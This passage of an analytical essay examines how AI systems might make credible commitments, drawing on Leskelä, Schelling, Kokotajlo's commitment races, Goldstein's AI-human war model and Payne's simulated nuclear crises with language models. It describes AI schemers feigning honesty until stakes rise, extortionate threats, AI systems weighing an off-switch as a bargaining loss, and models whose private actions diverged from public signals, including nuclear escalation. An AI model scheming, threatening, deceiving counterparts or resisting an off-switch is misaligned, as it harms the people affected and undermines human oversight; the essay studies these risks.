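Agents could avoid the cost of a central arbitrator by relying on existing trust between some of them. In Leskelä's example, agents A and B trust each other because they share many internal parts, and B and C trust each other because of their shared history. A and C are too different to trust each other directly, but they can verify an agreement through B. Larger networks could work the same way, and agents could also sell one another their services as evaluators.

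The example depends on B judging both partners correctly and reporting honestly to each. C may also be reliable towards B, with whom it has a long history, but not towards a stranger. Leskelä assumes that trust largely carries over from one link to the next, but even small doubts add up. If each link is 90 per cent reliable and errors are independent, a chain of two links is 81 per cent reliable and a chain of four is about 66 per cent reliable.

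B would also expect to be paid. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula from cooperative game theory that divides a group's gains and gives more to members who connect the others. Suppose A and C can make a deal worth 90. If they trust each other directly, the formula gives them 45 each and B nothing. If they can deal only through B, all three get 30. This gives B a reason to help, but if B is paid only when a deal goes ahead, it has a reason to vouch for partners it doubts.

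Such chains might require few resources, but they would cover only agents that happened to have the right connections. Leskelä calls the path from this sketch to plausible practical scenarios "shaky", but thinks human researchers could deliberately create some of the links during development.

### Devices and delegates

An AI system could also use an automatic device, as the Soviet Union did in part with Perimeter. Others may be able to understand a simple device even if they cannot understand its owner. Leskelä thinks this simplicity is also the device's main limitation, because most interesting contracts are too complicated for it to represent. A clever owner could arrange the device's surroundings so that it never triggers, or no longer matters when it does. Where agents differ greatly in ability, the weaker ones may be unable to check a device even when its owner is sincere.

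Delegation fails for a different reason. Outsiders roughly understand how a company's manager will behave, but if an AI system appoints a delegate as complex as itself, they may find the delegate's commitments as hard to verify as the original system's. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. However, carrying out the agreement would probably still require a more generally capable agent, whose commitments would again be hard to verify.

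A delegate is also useless if others can talk it out of its position. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in scripted workplace chats where an agent had made a promise to one participant. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped the promise when anyone directly told them to, even someone other than its recipient. Smaller models made the opposite mistake and kept the promise even after its recipient had released them from it. Better training might correct both errors, but greater capability alone did not make these models better at keeping the right promises.

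### Reputation when the stakes rise

Reputation takes few resources to use and does not depend on how an agent is built. But an AI schemer, like a human one, can behave honestly until the stakes are high. Leskelä thinks this problem would be worse among AI systems competing to expand, because one of them might eventually be able to eliminate the others and would then have no future partners to worry about.

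Experiments with people support part of her argument. *Lying to appear honest* found that participants gave up money when stakes were low to look honest, which made lying for larger sums less damaging to their image. In *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, Belot and van de Ven (2019) found no evidence that honesty carries over. Participants who first had little to gain from lying still responded strongly when the incentive rose.

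A commenter replied that this problem with reputation might correct itself. If honesty at low stakes is weak evidence of trustworthiness, fewer schemers will bother with it, which makes it stronger evidence, until the two effects balance.

An example, with numbers that are not the commenter's, shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. In it, half of all agents are always honest, and the other half are schemers who will cheat when they can take a prize of 100. Cheating early gains a schemer 1 but exposes it. Partners will risk the prize of 100 only if an agent is at least two-thirds likely to be honest.

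If every schemer behaved well early on, a clean record would leave the chance of honesty at one half, and nobody would trust it. If no schemer behaved well early on, a clean record would prove honesty, so every schemer would want one. In equilibrium, half of the schemers behave well early on. A clean record is then informative, as the commenter said, because it raises the chance of honesty from one half to two thirds. But partners can trust only one in a hundred agents with clean records, because if they trusted more, every schemer would give up the early gain of 1 for a chance at 100. If the prize were 2 instead of 100, partners could trust half. Leskelä's problem therefore persists in equilibrium and worsens as the prize grows.

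The commenter also suggested that agents could use their early dealings to steer towards a world in which many small decisions settle important matters. This is the same idea as Schelling's instalments to the Red Cross, and it addresses the problem more directly because it limits what a party can gain from any one betrayal. It works only if the parties can divide what is at stake, which may be impossible if one of them could gain a decisive advantage in a single move.

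Language models have so far made little use of reputation. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, models that met a new partner each round and could see its recent record averaged 32 on the scale from 0 to 100. When they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, they averaged 23. The researchers had proved that this fuller information could support complete cooperation, but the models did not reach it. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Models that played repeatedly with the same partner averaged 59. Reputation performed poorly in these games even without the rising stakes that worry Leskelä.

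### Commitment between some agents but not others

Leskelä concludes that every approach has potentially serious drawbacks, though she can imagine many scenarios in which one or more of them works. Agents could also combine approaches, unless the main obstacle is the resources each one requires. Much depends on whether the gains from cooperation would justify the effort, and on whether hiding intentions takes fewer resources than uncovering them.

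Leskelä expects the ability to make commitments to vary between pairs of agents, depending on their location, design, history, values and willingness to cooperate. Copies of the same AI system might have an advantage that no two people have, because they could use something close to Tennenholtz's matching program. Comparing their networks would not be enough, because two copies of a language model can behave very differently if their owners have given them different instructions. Each copy would also need to see the other's instructions and be sure that nobody could change them later.

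Systems trained separately and by different methods would have no such advantage. Leskelä says humans "could even be much better at credibility and honesty" than these systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* partly supports her, finding that a language model's intentions can be significantly harder to judge than those of a person or an animal. The experiments on lying suggest that any human advantage comes more from how well people can read one another than from staying honest when the temptation to lie is large.

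## What stronger commitment would do to bargaining and conflict

Leskelä suggests in her introduction that AI systems able to make more credible commitments than states might avoid many of the conflicts that states fall into, but might also extort more from one another.

### Savings from promises, losses from threats

Even in peacetime, states that cannot trust each other's promises match their rivals' weapons, prepare for attacks that may never come and pass up trade that would require trust. Binding promises could prevent much of this. In the earlier example of a rising and a declining state, a binding promise of 50 would have prevented a war in which the two sides lost a total of 40. Leskelä thinks these benefits would matter even if developers gave AI systems broadly human goals, because human goals can contradict one another and systems that work in different domains could come to prioritise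 different outcomes.

Leskelä warns that more feasible threats could harm almost any set of goals, but she does not explain why. A likely reason is that a threatener can choose the harm to suit the target, so anything an agent values can be threatened.

Threats are destructive when they fail, since a successful threat only transfers something from the target to the threatener. In the small threat game from *The Strategy of Conflict*, say the threatener gains 1 if the threat works, and that if it fails, punishing the target loses the threatener 1 and the target 99. The threat is then worth making as long as it fails less than half the time. If it fails 40 per cent of the time, the threatener can expect to gain 0.2 and the target to lose about 40. An AI system that could punish others at little loss to itself would therefore have reason to make threats that often end badly.

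### A society in which every commitment holds

Commitment poses no practical difficulties in Schelling's "cross my heart" society, but other problems remain. In the earlier example, the buyer values the house at $20,000 and the seller will accept $15,000. Suppose that they split the difference at $17,500 if neither commits, and that the buyer can commit to paying no more than $16,000 and the seller to accepting no less than $19,000.

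| | Seller does not commit | Seller commits to $19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not commit | Each gains $2,500 | Buyer gains $1,000, seller $4,000 |
| Buyer commits to $16,000 | Buyer gains $4,000, seller $1,000 | No sale, no gain |

If one side commits first and the other hears of it in time, the first gets $4,000 of the $5,000. The house is still sold, so the commitment affects only how the $5,000 is divided. The same happens if only one side is able to commit. AI systems that could make themselves easy to verify might gain in this way at the expense of those that could not.

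Schelling then supposes that the two must bargain by letter. A commitment binds its author once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before hearing from each other, binding themselves to incompatible prices.

He gives no figures for how often this would happen, but they can be calculated from the table. Suppose each side must decide whether to commit without knowing what the other has done, but a side that does not commit learns of the other's commitment in time to accept it. If the seller commits with probability *q*, the buyer can expect 4,000(1 − *q*) from committing and 1,000*q* + 2,500(1 − *q*) from not committing. The two are equal when *q* is 0.6, and the same calculation applies to the seller.

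In the symmetric equilibrium, each side commits 60 per cent of the time. The sale fails 36 per cent of the time, and each side expects to gain $1,600. If neither had been able to commit, each would have gained $2,500. In two other equilibria, only one side commits, but the parties would need some way to settle which side that is.

Schelling adds that being unreachable can help a bargainer. News of the other side's commitment cannot deter someone who cannot receive messages, so the other side has to hold back if it knows this. This gives a bargainer a reason to avoid learning about its opponent.

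### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could end up in this position. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care, for instance, whether past malice created their current options. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. They also give in to credible threats, unless they worry enough about their reputation. Each wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. They would all be better off if everyone thought for longer first, but each gains by committing early, when it knows less.

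In his main example, two AI systems resolve early on to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Years later they meet and go to war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a reasonable division, and they can differ a good deal. Suppose two systems must divide 100 units of a resource, of which the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, or about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first insists on 67 and the second on 50, each considers the other's demand unreasonable.

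Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might carry out devastating threats even though people seldom do. An AI system could commit itself to lifelong revenge by altering its code, which a person cannot do on a whim. He also expects AI systems' commitments to be much more credible than people's, and thinks some systems may be harder to retaliate against. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily could not bind herself to do it.

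Kokotajlo is more confident than Leskelä that AI systems could make their commitments credible. An AI system may be able to rewrite itself quickly, but Leskelä describes the difficulty of proving to others what it has done. If nobody could ever verify a commitment, it would win no concessions and there would be no reason to race to make one. A race is most dangerous when verification works but takes time, because a system can then bind itself long before others find out, as in the bargaining by letter.

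Kokotajlo was not certain that this would be a big problem. He considered the objection that a system foolish enough to get drawn into such a race would also fall for many other bad arguments, and so be harmless. He hoped this was true but did not want to rely on it.

### Conditional commitments and softer deadlocks

Agents that can bind themselves can often do so conditionally. The buyer and seller could each adopt the rule "I will trade at $17,500 if you have adopted this rule, and otherwise I will insist on my own price". If the seller has adopted it, a buyer who also adopts it gains $2,500. A buyer who instead insists on $16,000 gains nothing, because the seller then insists on $19,000, and a buyer who makes no commitment pays $19,000 and gains $1,000. The seller has the same reason to adopt the rule if the buyer has.

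This is Tennenholtz's matching program applied to a house sale. It works only if each side can read the other's rule and both have chosen the same price. The two systems in Kokotajlo's example also had conditional commitments, since each would punish only bullies, but they fought because they disagreed about what counted as bullying.

The parties could also agree that no commitment becomes binding until a waiting period has passed, so that either could withdraw after seeing what the other did. But each might then hold out, hoping the other would withdraw first. The agreement would also fail if one of them could secretly bind itself immediately.

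Another approach lets the parties bargain as before but makes a deadlock less harmful. Leskelä cites Oesterheld and Conitzer on safe Pareto improvements, in which delegates with modified incentives reach outcomes that are better for at least one party and worse for none. The improvement is "safe" if the parties can know this without predicting how the bargaining will go.

Suppose the buyer and seller send delegates, and arrange for a deadlock to end in a short lease worth $500 to each side instead of nothing. If each delegate still commits 60 per cent of the time, each owner's expected gain rises from $1,600 to $1,780. But delegates who know that a deadlock is now less costly have a reason to commit more often. The table shows the symmetric equilibrium when a deadlock ends in the lease, in nothing, and in a costly fight.

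| Result for each side if both commit | Chance that each side commits | Chance of deadlock | Expected gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of $500 | 75% | 56% | $1,375 |
| No gain | 60% | 36% | $1,600 |
| Loss of $5,000 | 20% | 4% | $2,200 |

The lease leaves both owners worse off if their delegates take it into account. The prospect of a costly fight makes both sides more careful and better off on average, though they run a 4 per cent risk of disaster. The lease is a safe improvement only if the delegates bargain exactly as they would have without it, and each owner must be able to convince the other that its delegate will do so. The method therefore helps only agents that can already make some credible commitments.

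### Whether promises are easier to make credible than threats

Leskelä suggests that AI systems may find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Many ways of proving one's intentions require effort from the other side. A potential trading partner has a reason to make that effort, but the target of a threat may prefer not to learn more about the threat. She compares the threatener to a kidnapper who cannot get an enforceable contract. She also hopes that agents who build a shared arbitrator would add some minimal rules against using it for extortion, since these rules would benefit the participants on average.

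Schelling describes a similar defence, which is to be out of the threatener's reach. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot reach the family. Schelling suggests a perhaps impractical law that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. But he notes that being out of reach, or refusing to believe the threat, does not help once the threatener has committed and the message is on its way.

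Leskelä concedes in a footnote that an agent could bind itself to a threat whether or not the target listened, but calls this unwise. Whether it is unwise depends on what targets do when they are unsure whether the threat is real. In the threat game, a target that complies gets 0. If it defies the threat, it gains 1 if the threatener was bluffing and loses *X* if the threat was real. Complying is better once the probability that the threat is real exceeds 1/(1 + *X*). This threshold is 10 per cent if *X* is 9 and 1 per cent if *X* is 99.

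A threatener therefore needs less proof of its commitment when it threatens greater harm. Leskelä's asymmetry is strong for modest threats but weak for catastrophic ones, which matter most. A target that gave in whenever it saw a 1 per cent chance that a threat was real would attract bluffers, so it has a reason to commit to never giving in. But it would have to do this before the threatener committed, which would create another commitment race.

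The asymmetry also depends on the target's ability to refuse to look at the threatener's commitment. If the threatener could publish its commitment in a form anyone could check effortlessly, it would not need the target's help. The target could still avoid looking, but the threatener would have little reason to believe that it had. The target would also lose this protection if others could read minds without permission, though this would not always favour the threatener. Others could see whether the threatener was reluctant to carry out the threat, and the threatener could see whether the target was determined to resist. The advantage would again go to whoever had committed first.

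Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats but may be unable to represent a complicated trade contract. A target can often understand such a device without cooperating with its owner. In Schelling's example, a person carrying explosives that will obviously go off if anyone attacks him may deter an attack better if he has no control over them. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which found that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. Some of the most destructive threats may therefore be among the easiest to make credible.

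It would be hard to write a rule against extortion for an arbitrator to apply. The house buyer's bet gets him $1,500 more than an even split would, although he threatens only to walk away. A ban on all threats of punishment would also rule out threats that deter attacks.

Schelling describes a narrower restriction, which limits the matters negotiators can consider. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and automobiles, one may threaten to raise an unrelated tariff purely as a punishment. The threat is ineffective if the other country's negotiators have no authority to consider other goods. An arbitrator could likewise refuse to verify commitments on matters unrelated to the deal. This would stop some extortion through the arbitrator, but a threatener could still build its own commitment device.

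*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), a post that lists Leskelä's among its references, argues that the asymmetry runs the other way for fanatics. Their threats are more credible than their promises, because others know that fanatics consider them evil and deserving of punishment. Nazi Germany, for example, invaded the Soviet Union despite their non-aggression pact. In Schelling's terms, a fanatic who wants to punish his enemies is giving a warning and does not need to bind himself. Leskelä's asymmetry applies to agents that would prefer not to carry out their threats. If others knew that an AI system was spiteful, its threats would be credible without their help.

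### War between AI systems and people

The post on fanaticism also distinguishes commitment races, in which the ability to commit contributes to conflict, from commitment problems, in which the inability to commit does. The philosopher Simon Goldstein addresses commitment problems in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power and whose goals conflict with people's, a case that Leskelä mostly sets aside.

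Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been such a war. He also expects power to shift towards the AI systems, perhaps in sudden jumps. People could not then trust AI systems to keep to today's terms, which is the problem Powell describes between states. Some of the obvious compromises would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI systems in later negotiations, while being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them.

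A war might also be hard to limit. In Goldstein's model, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. So each side would limit its fighting if it expected the other to. Human enemies can often coordinate on an obvious limit, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. AI systems might have no territory, cities or civilians, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's.

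A credible commitment to restraint by either side would solve this last problem, because the other side would then get 0.4 from holding back and only 0.3 from total war. Both sides would gain from the commitment, whereas in the house sale the side that commits first gains at the other's expense. But the other side would have to be able to verify the commitment, whether people or an AI system made it.

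Most of Goldstein's proposals do not depend on this. They include limits on the growth of AI capabilities, trade between people and AI systems, and a physical territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica. He also suggests that developers build AI systems with many different architectures, to make it harder for the systems to coordinate against people. Leskelä expects such differences to make it harder for AI systems to trust one another's commitments, so they could also make war among the systems more likely, a risk Goldstein does not discuss.

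### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne tested how language models behave when they can make threats and promises but cannot bind themselves to keep them. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the action did not have to match the signal.

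On average, the models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time. Claude's matched 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it often did more than it had announced. Leskelä warns about this kind of shift as stakes rise.

GPT-5.2 had a different weakness. In games without a deadline, its opponents learned that it would show restraint. It had not bound itself to resist, so they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, when its opponent expected a conventional attack. A simulated accident turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

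At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Payne found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and that conflicts escalated faster when both sides considered each other credible. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. These results come from a small number of games, and the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so it is hard to separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. The models are also older than today's best.

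The games test reputation and stated intentions, and give little evidence of what the models would do with a real commitment device. A model could announce that it would retaliate, but it could not remove its option to hold back, or promise restraint in a way that its opponent could enforce. Tewolde and colleagues gave models enforceable contracts in much less hostile games, and cooperation rose sharply. But those contracts required both sides to agree, so neither experiment let a model bind itself to a threat without the target's consent.
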